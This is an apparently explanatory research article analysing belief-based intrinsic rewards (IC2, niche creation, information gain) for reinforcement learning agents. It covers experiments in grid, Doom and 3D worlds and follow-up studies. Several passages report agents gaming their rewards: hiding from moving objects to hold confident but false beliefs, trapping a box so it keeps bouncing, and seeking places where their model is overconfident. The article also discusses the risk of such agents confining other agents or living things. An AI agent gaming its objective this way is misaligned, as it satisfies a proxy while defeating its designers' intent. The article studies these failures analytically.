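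An agent scored by the bell-curve fit would try to keep the places the goat visits close together, which the exact visitation entropy rewards only if the places begin to overlap. Suppose the agent always knows where the goat is to within about a metre, and the goat spends half the episode at each of two places. If the places are well apart, the exact visitation entropy is 1 bit higher than for a goat that stays in one place, whatever the distance between them. The fitted entropy is 2.4 bits higher if the places are 10 metres apart and 5.6 bits higher if they are 100 metres apart.

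## What trained agents did under each objective

The scores for the four-cell world show which action each reward favours, but an agent that learns from camera images may not find that action. Rhinehart and colleagues trained agents on each of the five belief-based rewards in worlds where things move around out of sight. None of these agents received a reward for completing a task.

### Three worlds with something to stop

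Standard test worlds for reinforcement learning hide little from the agent, so Rhinehart and colleagues built two worlds and took a third from the game Doom. In each, the agent sees part of its surroundings as an image and can act on the things that move.

| World | Hidden from the agent | What the agent can do about it | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | particles outside a small square around the agent | tag a particle in view, which stops it for good | 100 |
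| DefendTheCenter (Doom) | monsters outside the agent's field of view | shoot monsters | 500 |
| OneRoomCapture3D | a bouncing box, unless the agent is facing it | freeze the box from nearby, or trap it against a wall | 150 |

The small version of TwoRoom is a five-by-five grid with two particles, and the agent sees a three-by-three area. The large version is a 15-by-15 grid with five particles, and the agent sees a five-by-five area. In both, the particles start at random places in the busy room and bounce off its walls.

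In DefendTheCenter, the agent stands in a circular arena while monsters close in. At each step, it must turn left, turn right or shoot. In OneRoomCapture3D, it walks around a large room that also contains the box.

Rhinehart and colleagues measured how often the agent had objects in view and how well it controlled them. In TwoRoom and OneRoomCapture3D, they also calculated the entropy of the places each object occupied during an episode. This measure uses the objects' true positions, so an agent can't improve it by holding a confident but false belief.

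They trained each agent three times, with different random seeds, and evaluated it after 5 million steps. With 50 episodes per seed, that makes 150 episodes per method. They compared the belief-based rewards with four other methods:

- *random*, which picks every action with equal probability;
- *oracle*, which has information the other agents lack. In TwoRoom and OneRoomCapture3D it is a script that knows where everything is and freezes the nearest moving object. In Doom it is a network trained on the game's own score;
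- *SMiRL*, which rewards familiar camera images;
- *empowerment*, which rewards the agent for being in situations where its actions could strongly influence what it observes later.

### How much the agents controlled

The table gives the averages that Rhinehart and colleagues report.

| Agent | Particles stopped, small TwoRoom | Particles stopped, large TwoRoom | Time with the box captured | Monsters killed |
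|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 58% | 73% | 28.2 |
| Niche creation plus information gain | 92% | 67% | 84% | 0 |
| Niche creation | 50% | 0% | 39% | 10.0 |
| Certainty | 6% | 0% | 29% | 7.2 |
| Information gain | 0% | 26% | 57% | 0.2 |
| SMiRL | 25% | 11% | 46% | 7.6 |
| Empowerment | 0% | 0% | 49% | 16.2 |
| Random | 61% | 27% | 54% | 14.2 |
| Oracle | 98% | 89% | 95% | 28.0 |

Only agents trained with IC2 beat random play in all four tests. Agents trained with niche creation plus information gain did better than the IC2 agents in the large TwoRoom and in the test with the box, but they killed no monsters. Rhinehart and colleagues overlook this in their summary, where they say that agents trained with either reward found and shot the monsters.

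In the small TwoRoom, the niche creation agent's 50% was below the 61% reached by random play. An agent that acts at random often tags a particle by accident there, because one action in six is a tag and the agent's view can cover nine of the 25 cells.

Rhinehart and colleagues conclude that IC2 approached expert performance in several environments. The results support this for the small TwoRoom and for Doom, where its game score was 2,506 against the oracle's 2,551, but less so for the large TwoRoom, where the agent left 42% of the particles moving. The entropy of the particles' positions there was 3.13 for IC2, 1.02 for the oracle, and 3.32 for agents that never saw or touched a particle. IC2's entropy may have been so high because it stopped many particles late in the episode, after they had already visited many cells.

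Empowerment agents stopped no particles in either version of TwoRoom, possibly because tags are permanent and each stopped particle leaves the agent with one fewer thing to influence.

### Agents that watched

How much the agents saw helps explain what they did. The last column gives the average number of monsters in view, and the other columns give the share of particles in view or the share of time the box was in view.

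| Agent | Small TwoRoom | Large TwoRoom | Box | Monsters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 66% | 46% | 67% | 0.94 |
| Niche creation plus information gain | 94% | 50% | 88% | 1.16 |
| Niche creation | 46% | 0% | 1% | 0.75 |
| Certainty | 1% | 0% | 16% | 0.92 |
| Information gain | 55% | 23% | 54% | 1.15 |
| SMiRL | 27% | 9% | 20% | 0.89 |
| Empowerment | 46% | 0% | 22% | 0.86 |
| Random | 28% | 14% | 16% | 0.90 |
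| Oracle | 91% | 46% | 96% | 0.80 |

The information-gain agent in the small TwoRoom kept more than half of the particles in view and stopped none of them. In Doom, it turned until it saw a monster close by, then swung its view back and forth with the monster in the middle. A nearby monster fills much of the image and moves unpredictably, so each new image gives the agent new information, and shooting the monster would remove that source. Rhinehart and colleagues plotted the reward over time in a similar Doom scene, and it was high when a monster appeared nearby and low when one vanished after a shot.

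The paper reports that information-gain agents generally observed moving objects without interfering. Its figures support this in the small TwoRoom and in Doom. In the other two tests, these agents controlled objects about as much as random play did.

### Agents that hid

SMiRL agents in TwoRoom often stayed in the dark room and left the particles moving, as one would expect from a reward for familiar images. In the small version, they still saw 27% of the particles on average, almost the same as with random play, but they stopped far fewer.

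The certainty and niche creation agents hid more. The certainty agent saw 1% of the particles in the small TwoRoom, the niche creation agent had the box in view 1% of the time, and neither saw any particles in the large TwoRoom. Both rewards use the agent's beliefs about hidden states, which was supposed to remove the advantage of looking away.

The niche creation agent found a way to hide even in Doom, where it had no dark room. It shot the monsters it could see at the start, then alternated between turning left and right, which kept its view on the area it had just cleared. The certainty agent behaved much the same, but it killed fewer monsters and had more of them in view. The IC2 agent usually kept turning in one direction and shot the monsters it came across.

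### The box that kept bouncing

IC2 agents tended to walk up to the box and freeze it. Agents trained with niche creation plus information gain tended instead to trap it against a wall with their bodies. The box then bounced between the wall and the agent at every step, which still counted as captured.

The entropy of the box's position was −0.96 for IC2, −0.06 for niche creation plus information gain, 0.12 for random play and −2.58 for the oracle. (The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative.) If these figures are in nats, the IC2 agent confined the box to about a third of the area it covered under random play, and the agent trained on niche creation plus information gain confined it to about five sixths. Yet the second agent held the box captive for more of the episode than the IC2 agent did.

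Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that the agent let the box keep moving somewhat because movement brings more information gain. They add that some training runs with this reward went worse than others. Bad runs could help explain the high entropy, but not why the agent captured the box more often than the IC2 agent.

Under the exact definitions, trapping can't beat freezing in the long run. The information an agent gains about an object's position can't exceed, on average, the entropy of the places the object visits, so the penalty for movement at least cancels the gain. But the paper's formula can overestimate information gain when the agent is unsure of the previous state, as noted earlier. Small, hard-to-follow movements may therefore have earned too much reward in training.

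Rhinehart and colleagues also plotted the rewards over the first 20 steps of three episodes with the box, scaling each reward to run from 0 to 1:

- When the agent turned to look at the box and did nothing else, only the certainty reward was high.
- When it walked over to trap the box, the niche creation and IC2 rewards fell until the box was trapped, then rose.
- When it froze the box, information gain was low and the other rewards were high.

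An agent with niche creation or IC2 therefore has to accept lower rewards for a while to trap the box, which is worthwhile only if the episode is long enough.

### Comparison with the calculated scores

In the four-cell world, watching yields the most information gain, and the agents trained on information gain in the small TwoRoom and in Doom did watch. The results for niche creation plus information gain also fit the calculations. Under that reward, an agent has no reason to stop a particle that jumps at random, but a strong reason to stop one it can predict. Particles that bounce off walls are probably fairly predictable, and the agents stopped 92% of them in the small TwoRoom. The monsters in Doom are hard to predict, and the agents killed none. Rhinehart and colleagues speculate that information gain outweighed niche creation in Doom, which is consistent with this explanation.

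The results for niche creation contradict the calculations. Niche creation is the only one of the five rewards that favours stopping the particle over everything else, yet its agents stopped fewer things than random play in every test. The certainty reward should at least have led agents to look for the particles and, with two particles and a narrow view, also to stop one.

The learned model may explain this. If it loses track of particles that are out of view, an agent in an empty room will have a sharp belief, because the model represents no particles there to be uncertain about. In the busy room, the agent's beliefs will be vaguer until it learns to stop the particles. Certainty and niche creation both penalize that vagueness, so agents may learn to leave the busy room before they learn how tagging helps. IC2 doesn't penalize vague beliefs, and the information-gain term rewards looking,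 so agents with either reward may stay long enough to learn this. This is a conjecture, but it agrees with Rhinehart and colleagues' view that niche creation needs an added term that encourages exploration.

IC2 succeeded even though its formula also permits a steady but vague belief, which an agent could hold by staying in TwoRoom's dark room. The IC2 agents went to the particles instead, perhaps because a vague belief is hard to keep steady.

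Another possible explanation is that the agents succeeded partly because their model was imprecise. According to the appendix of Rhinehart and colleagues, the model builds each belief from five sampled latent states. Five samples can't cover a wide range of possibilities evenly, so the belief about an unseen particle may jump around from one step to the next. IC2 would penalize these jumps, and the agent could end them by stopping the particle. If this explanation is right, a better model might make hiding more attractive.

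The plotted episodes can't answer this question, because the agent never permanently looks away from a moving box in any of them. A direct test would place a trained IC2 agent in the dark room and record its reward and the entropy of its beliefs.

### How far to trust the results

Each average covers 150 episodes, but these come from only three training runs per method. The 50 episodes with each trained agent mostly show the same habits, so comparing two rewards amounts to comparing two groups of three agents. The gap between 95% and 6% of particles stopped is probably too large to be luck, but the gap between 73% and 84% of time with the box captured could well be luck, especially since one of the two rewards gave results that varied between runs.

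Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Stopping particles should lower the entropy of their positions, but in the large TwoRoom, random agents stopped 27% of the particles and the entropy was 3.40, slightly higher than the 3.32 for agents that left every particle alone.

The choice of worlds also favors the hypothesis. Rhinehart and colleagues looked for worlds with hidden, moving things that the agent can affect, and in two of the three they supplied an action that immediately and permanently freezes an object. The agent therefore had to learn when to use this action, but not how to stop an object. Building a fence for a goat would take many steps, and the goat would be no easier to predict until the fence was finished. The agents that trapped the box with their bodies came closest to working out their own way to stop an object.

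The experiments therefore support only the claim that, in small worlds with an easy way to stop things, a reward for steady beliefs can lead an agent to look for moving objects and stop them. The exact form of the reward matters a great deal, and niche creation, the form closest to the stated goal of low visitation entropy, did poorly.

### Later tests

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of these experiments or a later test of the IC2 reward in a world with hidden things to stop. The University of Toronto's *Intrinsic Control* page, from Rhinehart's laboratory, lists nothing on the subject after 2021. It does list a related method from that year, in which two policies take turns controlling one agent. One steers it toward surprising situations and the other back toward predictable ones, so the agent can't settle in the first quiet place it finds.

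The closest later experiment is in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024), whose co-author Glen Berseth also worked on SMiRL and IC2. It trained agents in a world where butterflies fly around at random until the agent catches them. The agent sees the whole map and can't avoid seeing the butterflies by looking away, so a reward for familiar observations amounts to a reward for a steady world. Agents with this reward learned to catch butterflies. In a maze where nothing else moved, agents with the same reward learned to stand still, while agents rewarded for surprise found the goal.

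Hugessen and colleagues therefore let the agent choose between the two rewards. Before each episode, an algorithm selects whether the agent should seek or avoid surprise. It favours the option that has moved the entropy of the visited states further from that of random play, in either direction. The agent learned to seek surprise in the maze and avoid it in Tetris.

Whether the adaptive agent caught or avoided butterflies depended on the size of the map. On a 32 by 32 map, a random agent catches few butterflies, so catching them changes the entropy a lot, and the adaptive agent caught more than half. On a 10 by 10 map, even a random agent catches most of them, so avoiding them changes the entropy about as much as catching them, and the adaptive agent learned to avoid them. These results are averages over five training runs per method. The experiment provides no evidence about hidden states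 because the agent can see the full state.

Zamboni and colleagues tested beliefs under limited sight, with 16 runs per method, though their agents tried to visit many states rather than few. Whether the reward used observations or beliefs made little difference when the sensors were accurate and every move succeeded. With noisier sensors, agents with the observation-based reward got worse at covering the grid, while those with the belief-based reward still did well. This supports Rhinehart and colleagues' case for scoring beliefs instead of camera images. But the grids contain nothing for the agent to stop, so the tests can't show whether such a reward leads to control.

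Other work since 2021 has used falling uncertainty to guide sensing or exploration:

- *Active Inference and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests information gain as a reward in a driving task where the agent observes its speed but not its position. Over ten seeds, agents with rewards of this kind learned significantly faster in the deterministic version than agents rewarded for prediction errors.
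- *Active Sensing with Predictive Coding and Uncertainty Minimization* (2023) has an agent choose where to look by how much it expects its uncertainty to fall, with no outside reward.
- *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) adds a bonus for falling belief entropy to a task reward. The bonus shrinks from one match to the next, so that the agent explores early and uses what it has learned later.

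The agents in the first two studies gain nothing by keeping their environment from changing. In the third study, the task reward would make it hard to tell whether an agent intervened to reduce its uncertainty or to win.

### Other robots and living things

Rhinehart and colleagues warn that such agents might trap or harm other robots and living things, and the Doom results make this warning more concrete. The IC2 agent had no reward for killing, yet it killed as many monsters as an agent trained on the game's score. Its objective treated monsters, like particles, only as sources of change. Rhinehart and colleagues make an exception for a robot that expects more certainty from cooperating, but this offers limited protection because confinement can bring more certainty than cooperation. A caged dog, for example, is easier to predict than a trained one.

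Rhinehart and colleagues call for a precise description of the environments where people shouldn't deploy such an agent. They didn't test several robots together, since none of their environments contains a second learning agent.

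## When the agent must learn the model behind its beliefs

In the four-cell world, the agent knows how the particle moves. An agent that learns from camera images has to estimate such rules, and its beliefs are only as accurate as those estimates. The certainty reward does not penalize errors in the estimates because entropy measures only confidence.

Let *p* be the belief that a correct model would give the agent, and *q* the belief it actually holds. If someone told the agent the true state, its average surprise would be

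−Σ p log₂ q = H(p) + KL( p ‖ q )

If the model is correct, *q* equals *p*, the divergence is zero, and the average surprise equals the belief entropy H(q), so the agent can judge its accuracy by its confidence. If the model is wrong, H(q) can be near zero while the average surprise is high. The agent can't calculate that surprise because it never sees the true state.

### Objects that the model leaves out

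An agent has no reason to look for a goat that its model doesn't represent. Likewise, an agent in the four-cell world has no reason to look for the particle if its model represents only the walls. Every belief then has zero entropy, and all five belief-based rewards are zero whether the agent hides, watches or stops the particle.

Training can cause this blindness in the IC2 model. The training loss for each image is the error in the reconstructed image plus the divergence between the forecast and the updated belief. An error of *d* in one colour value adds d²/2 nats to the loss. Suppose a small object covers four pixels with three colour values each, differs from the background by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and jumps at random among 16 separate places.

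- If the latent state leaves the object out, the best reconstruction is a faint blur over all 16 places, and the error costs about 2 bits per image.
- If the latent state includes the object, each image has to move the belief from 16 equally likely places to one, which costs 4 bits.

Training therefore favours leaving the object out. It would favour including an object with four times the area, because the penalty for omitting it would be about 8 bits, or a small object that moves predictably, because the forecast would already be nearly right. The objects most likely to be left out are small and hard to predict, and an agent that is supposed to reduce its uncertainty has the most reason to look for those.

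### Confidence without accuracy

A model can also include an object and be wrong about it. The sluggish particle from an earlier section stays in its cell with probability 0.9 at each step. It has a 59% chance of staying there for five steps in a row, and a model fitted only to five such steps would predict that it never moves. Suppose the agent's last reading leaves it 97% sure of the particle's cell, with 1% for each of the others, and the agent then looks away for 20 steps.

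| Model | Probability of the last-seen cell | Belief entropy | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 29% | 1.99 bits | 1.99 bits |
| "Never moves" | 97% | 0.24 bits | 4.72 bits |

The agent with the wrong model scores almost as well as if it had stopped the particle. Under the IC2 reward it gets the highest possible score, because its belief doesn't change. Another look would probably expose the error, but the agent has little reason to take one, because under its model a look can provide at most 0.24 bits.

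Maximizing the reward also selects for errors of this kind. Suppose the agent can go to ten places, each of which would leave it with 1 bit of uncertainty under a correct model. If its estimates of that uncertainty have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 bits, the lowest of the ten estimates will average about 0.69 bits. The agent goes to that place only because its model is too confident there.

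### Noise that counts as part of the state

A television tuned to static provides no information about the house if the model treats the static as noise in the image. But a model can also make the picture part of the latent state, as one more thing that changes at random. Both models forecast the same images. For a screen with eight blocks that flicker independently between black and white, they give:

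| How the model treats the static | Entropy of the next observation | Ambiguity | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the image | 8 bits | 8 bits | 0 |
| Part of the latent state | 8 bits | 0 | 8 bits |

With the second model, an agent rewarded for information gain prefers watching the television to watching the randomly jumping particle, from which it gains only 2 bits per look. An agent rewarded for certainty also has a reason to watch the television, because looking away leaves it with 8 bits of uncertainty about the screen. To avoid that uncertainty, it has to keep watching or unplug the television. An agent that minimizes visitation entropy has a reason to unplug it.

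The IC2 model assumes that noise affects each colour value separately and always by the same amount. By the arithmetic above, its training would leave static that flickers pixel by pixel out of the latent state, but would include static whose blocks cover two or more pixels. Unpredictable movement of anything large enters the latent state in the same way, so a monster in Doom could keep an information-gain agent watching.

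### A second policy that explores for the model

The reward for IC2's exploration policy approximates the expected model information gain, the amount by which the next observation should change the agent's beliefs about the model's parameters θ:

I(o; θ) = E[ KL( p(θ | o, past data) ‖ p(θ | past data) ) ]

Unlike state information gain, this quantity runs out. Suppose someone keeps flipping a fair coin in front of an agent that starts with no idea of the coin's bias, and half of the flips come up heads. The next flip then provides:

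| Flips so far | Information about which side is up | Information about the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| 10 | 1 bit | 0.058 bits |
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.0070 bits |
| 10,000 | 1 bit | 0.00007 bits |

After 100 coin flips, an agent that seeks information about its model can learn more almost anywhere else. It would also stop watching the television once it had learned that the static is random.

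Calculating the gain exactly is too expensive for a neural network, so Rhinehart and colleagues use an ensemble of seven models of how the latent state changes. Each model assigns a probability to the latent state that the agent apparently reached, and the exploration reward is the variance of the logarithms of these probabilities. Three cases show what this variance can detect:

| Situation | Probabilities from the seven models | Variance |
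|---|---|---|
| A fair coin, after many flips | all 0.5 | 0 |
| A particle, after little data | four give 0.9, three give 0.1 | 1.18 |
| A mistake that all seven share | all 0.01 | 0 |

The ensemble correctly ignores the coin and directs the agent to the particle. But it also ignores the shared mistake, even though every model gave the outcome a low probability. This is because an ensemble detects disagreement between models, and models trained on the same data can make the same false prediction.

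The exploration reward also depends on latent states, so an object that the latent state leaves out causes no disagreement. The exploration policy can then find the object only by accident, and even many images of it won't help if leaving it out still gives a lower training loss. Rhinehart and colleagues expect that random exploration may sometimes be enough to train a good model, but they acknowledge that their method is limited by how well such models can represent beliefs.

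The control policy may not learn to use the model, even if the model is good. It learns only from its own episodes, not from the exploration policy's encounters with moving objects. If it settles in an empty room early in training, the model may keep learning about the particles next door while the control policy never tries to stop one. Rhinehart and colleagues mention that a learning algorithm that can use another policy's data would reduce this problem.

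### Keeping the reward out of the model

IC2 also prevents the control policy's training from changing the model, which removes the easy way to cheat described earlier. Rhinehart and colleagues note that earlier work with a single policy allowed such changes.

The separation doesn't make the model accurate. The model's own training can still leave out small objects, and the control policy can still seek out places where the model is overconfident. The policy also collects half of the new episodes that the model learns from, so if it stays in an empty room for all of them, at least half of the new data shows an empty room.

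### How large a bonus for learning should be

Learning is the only goal of IC2's exploration policy. Many other agents add a bonus for learning to their task reward, and the size of the bonus determines how much learning counts against the task. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) analyses such agents in worlds with a finite number of states and actions and episodes of fixed length. It measures performance by *regret*, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the world and acts optimally. If regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, the average loss per episode never shrinks, but if it grows as the square root of that number, the average loss approaches zero.

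The bonus has to offset unlucky samples that make a good action look worse than it is. After *N* tries, an agent's estimate of an action's value typically has an error proportional to 1/√N, but model information gain about transitions, which Kandemir and Çelikok call novelty, shrinks faster, as 1/N. In the coin example, between 100 and 10,000 flips, the information each flip gives about the bias falls by a factor of 100, while the typical error in the estimated frequency of heads falls only by a factor of ten, from 0.05 to 0.005.

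Suppose a safe action always leads to a state worth 0.5 points. A risky action leads to a state worth 1 point with probability 0.6 and otherwise to a state worth 0, so it is better on average. The agent initially knows nothing about this probability. For each action, it adds the information gain in nats to its estimate of the average points, then takes the action with the higher total.

The agent tries the risky action first. With probability 0.4 the try fails, which lowers the agent's estimate to 0.33. The bonus is then 0.14, for a total of 0.47, so the agent switches to the safe action. Because it then learns nothing new about the risky action, that action's total stays at 0.47 and the agent never tries it again. If the weight of the bonus is doubled, the agent still abandons the risky action after two failures in a row, which have a probability of 0.16.

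Kandemir and Çelikok call this being locked out of the best action. They consider a greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest total, and prove that for any fixed weight there is a world with four states, two actions and two steps per episode in which the agent has at least a 1/24 chance of being locked out. Its regret then grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

The corrected bonus is the square root of the information gain, which shrinks as 1/√N, multiplied by the range of possible future rewards and a logarithmic factor. In the example, the bonus after one failure is at least twice the square root of 0.14, or 0.74, which raises the total to 1.07. Even with this minimum bonus, the agent would need at least nine failures in a row to give up on the risky action, and the probability of nine in a row is about 0.03%. With this correction, if the agent's representation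 of the states is exact, regret grows only as the square root of the number of steps, apart from logarithmic factors.

For a fixed task, the corrected bonus still has no advantage over established methods. Kandemir and Çelikok's regret bound for it is higher than their bound for Bayes-UCBVI, a planner whose bonus depends on how uncertain the value of each action is. The corrected bonus does better if an adversary chooses a new goal for every episode after seeing the agent's data. Bayes-UCBVI can then keep failing, because its estimates are reliable for a goal fixed in advance but not for one chosen to exploit their errors. The corrected bonus rewards information regardless of the goal, so it covers any goal the adversary might choose.

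Kandemir and Çelikok's results also cover information about states. In a world with random transitions, this information never runs out, so an agent that seeks it can keep choosing a worse action with unpredictable results even if it already knows every transition and reward. They describe this as an instance of the television problem. They disclose that AI agents found the counterexamples behind their lower bounds, and say they checked the results repeatedly.

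### What applies to agents without a task

An agent without a task reward has no regret in this sense, because it has no best action to compare its choices against. Kandemir and Çelikok also assume in most of their analysis that the agent's observations reveal everything it needs to know about the current state, so their theorems don't cover belief entropy.

The 1/N rate carries over because it comes from learning itself. Kandemir and Çelikok note that the lock-out result also applies to simple versions of ensemble bonuses. But a competing task reward can't lock out IC2's exploration policy, because that policy has no task reward. For a single step, taking the square root wouldn't change the policy's choice, because the most informative action would still score highest.

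The square-root correction can change the choice between longer plans. Suppose one plan provides 0.04 nats at its first step and nothing at its second, while another provides 0.015 nats at each step. The first plan has the higher sum (0.04 against 0.03), but the second has the higher sum of square roots (0.24 against 0.20). The correction therefore favours spreading exploration over several poorly known places.

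Combining certainty and model information gain in one reward with a fixed weight would probably bring the mismatch back. After a few unlucky attempts to make a better place predictable, an agent could settle for a place where it is already fairly certain.

### Learning which differences matter

An agent with a learned model also has to decide which raw states to treat as the same. Such a grouping is called an abstraction. If the agent judges abstractions by how well they predict what it sees, it needs an observation model, which gives the probability of each raw state within a group. Curiosity about that model can misdirect the agent's exploration.

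Kandemir and Çelikok's example amounts to a choice between two doors. One leads to a single room worth 0.5 points. The other leads at random to one of many rooms that look different but are all worth slightly less. An agent that is curious about how often each room appears prefers the second door, because most visits show it a room it hasn't seen before. Suppose there are 1,000 such rooms, each worth 0.4 points, and the agent plays 500 episodes. If its preference for reward is weak enough, it earns on average at least 25 points less than it would by always choosing the first door. Always choosing the second door would earn 50 points less.

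The proof shows that curiosity about appearances is harmful even when the agent starts with the correct grouping and therefore knows that the differences don't matter. It doesn't cover an agent that still has to learn this, and some of the visits might be useful to such an agent.

An agent without an observation model can instead judge an abstraction by how well it predicts the abstraction's own labels, but this rewards the agent for ignoring differences. For example, an agent might land in room A or room B at random, with a different best action in each. With an abstraction that separates the rooms, the agent has to guess the next label with even odds at almost every step. With one that merges them, its prediction is nearly always right. The merged abstraction therefore scores higher, but an agent that acts on it picks the right action only half of the time. The agent can't discover the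 mistake from the labels, because they fit the merged abstraction perfectly.

A certainty reward would favour the merged version as well, since it leaves no doubt about which room the agent is in. The IC2 model has some protection against this, because merging two rooms that look different makes the reconstructed images worse. The protection is weak if the rooms differ in only a few pixels.

### Beliefs that the agent only imagines

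When an agent plans several steps ahead, it has no new images to correct its beliefs, so it relies on its model's forecasts. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) measured how much these imagined beliefs lose without the images. They trained a model similar to IC2's on 96,000 frames from the driving simulator CARLA. A planner then compared imagined drives using a version of expected free energy.

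To test whether the latent state contained information about obstacles, they trained a small network, called a probe, to detect obstacles from it. They used 100 drives with an obstacle and 100 without. For each drive, they first applied the probe to the belief that the model formed from real images. They then had the model predict up to 15 steps of the planned drive and applied the probe again.

The table gives the probability that a random drive with an obstacle scores higher than a random drive without one (the AUC), where 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the difference between the two groups' average scores.

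| Belief | AUC | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| From real images | 0.851 | 4.89 |
| After 1 imagined step | 0.788 | 3.59 |
| After 5 | 0.768 | 3.01 |
| After 10 | 0.742 | 2.54 |
| After 15 | 0.707 | 2.11 |

The planner also had an ensemble of five models whose disagreement was meant to signal uncertainty. This disagreement detected obstacles no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52 after one imagined step and 0.51 after 15. The five models seem to lose the obstacle in the same way, like the seven models in the earlier table that share a mistake.

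When the planner received the obstacles' coordinates from the simulator, the car avoided all 28 obstacles in 11 drives. Without these and related aids, it avoided none. Kwon and colleagues also tried preferences that strongly favoured a clear road, applied to beliefs formed from real images, but the car still avoided none.

The cause of this failure is less certain. The probe was trained on beliefs based on real images, so it may simply decode imagined ones poorly. Kwon and colleagues argue that a fixed mismatch would cause a single drop instead of a steady decline, but the mismatch could also grow as the imagined states drift away from real ones. A probe trained on imagined states would be a better test. The researchers also had no record of whether an obstacle should still be ahead at each imagined step, so part of the decline might be correct. The study covers only one trained model.

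When an agent plans by expected belief entropy, the effect depends on how an object fades. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a goat is behind a hedge, and looking would show for certain whether it is there.

| Forecast probability that the goat is there | Predicted entropy | Expected information from looking |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Fades to 50% | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
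| Fades to 1% | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits |

If the predicted probability of the goat drifts toward even odds, the agent overestimates the value of looking. If it falls to near zero instead, the agent expects to be almost certain without looking and plans as if there were no goat. Kwon and colleagues didn't measure belief entropy, so their results don't show which of these happens. The ensemble can't distinguish the two cases either, because its five models can agree that the odds are even just as easily as they can agree that the road is empty.

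IC2 calculates its rewards from beliefs that incorporate real images, and it doesn't plan with imagined futures. But images of an empty room provide little information about a particle next door, so the agent's belief about that particle rests on a chain of forecasts, much as it would in an imagined future. The IC2 model trains on sequences of at most 50 steps, while episodes last 100 steps in TwoRoom and 500 in Doom. Training therefore doesn't directly reward tracking a particle for more than 50 steps. This fits the previous section's conjecture that the certainty agents settled in the empty room because their model lost track of the particles, provided that the model became confident rather than uncertain.
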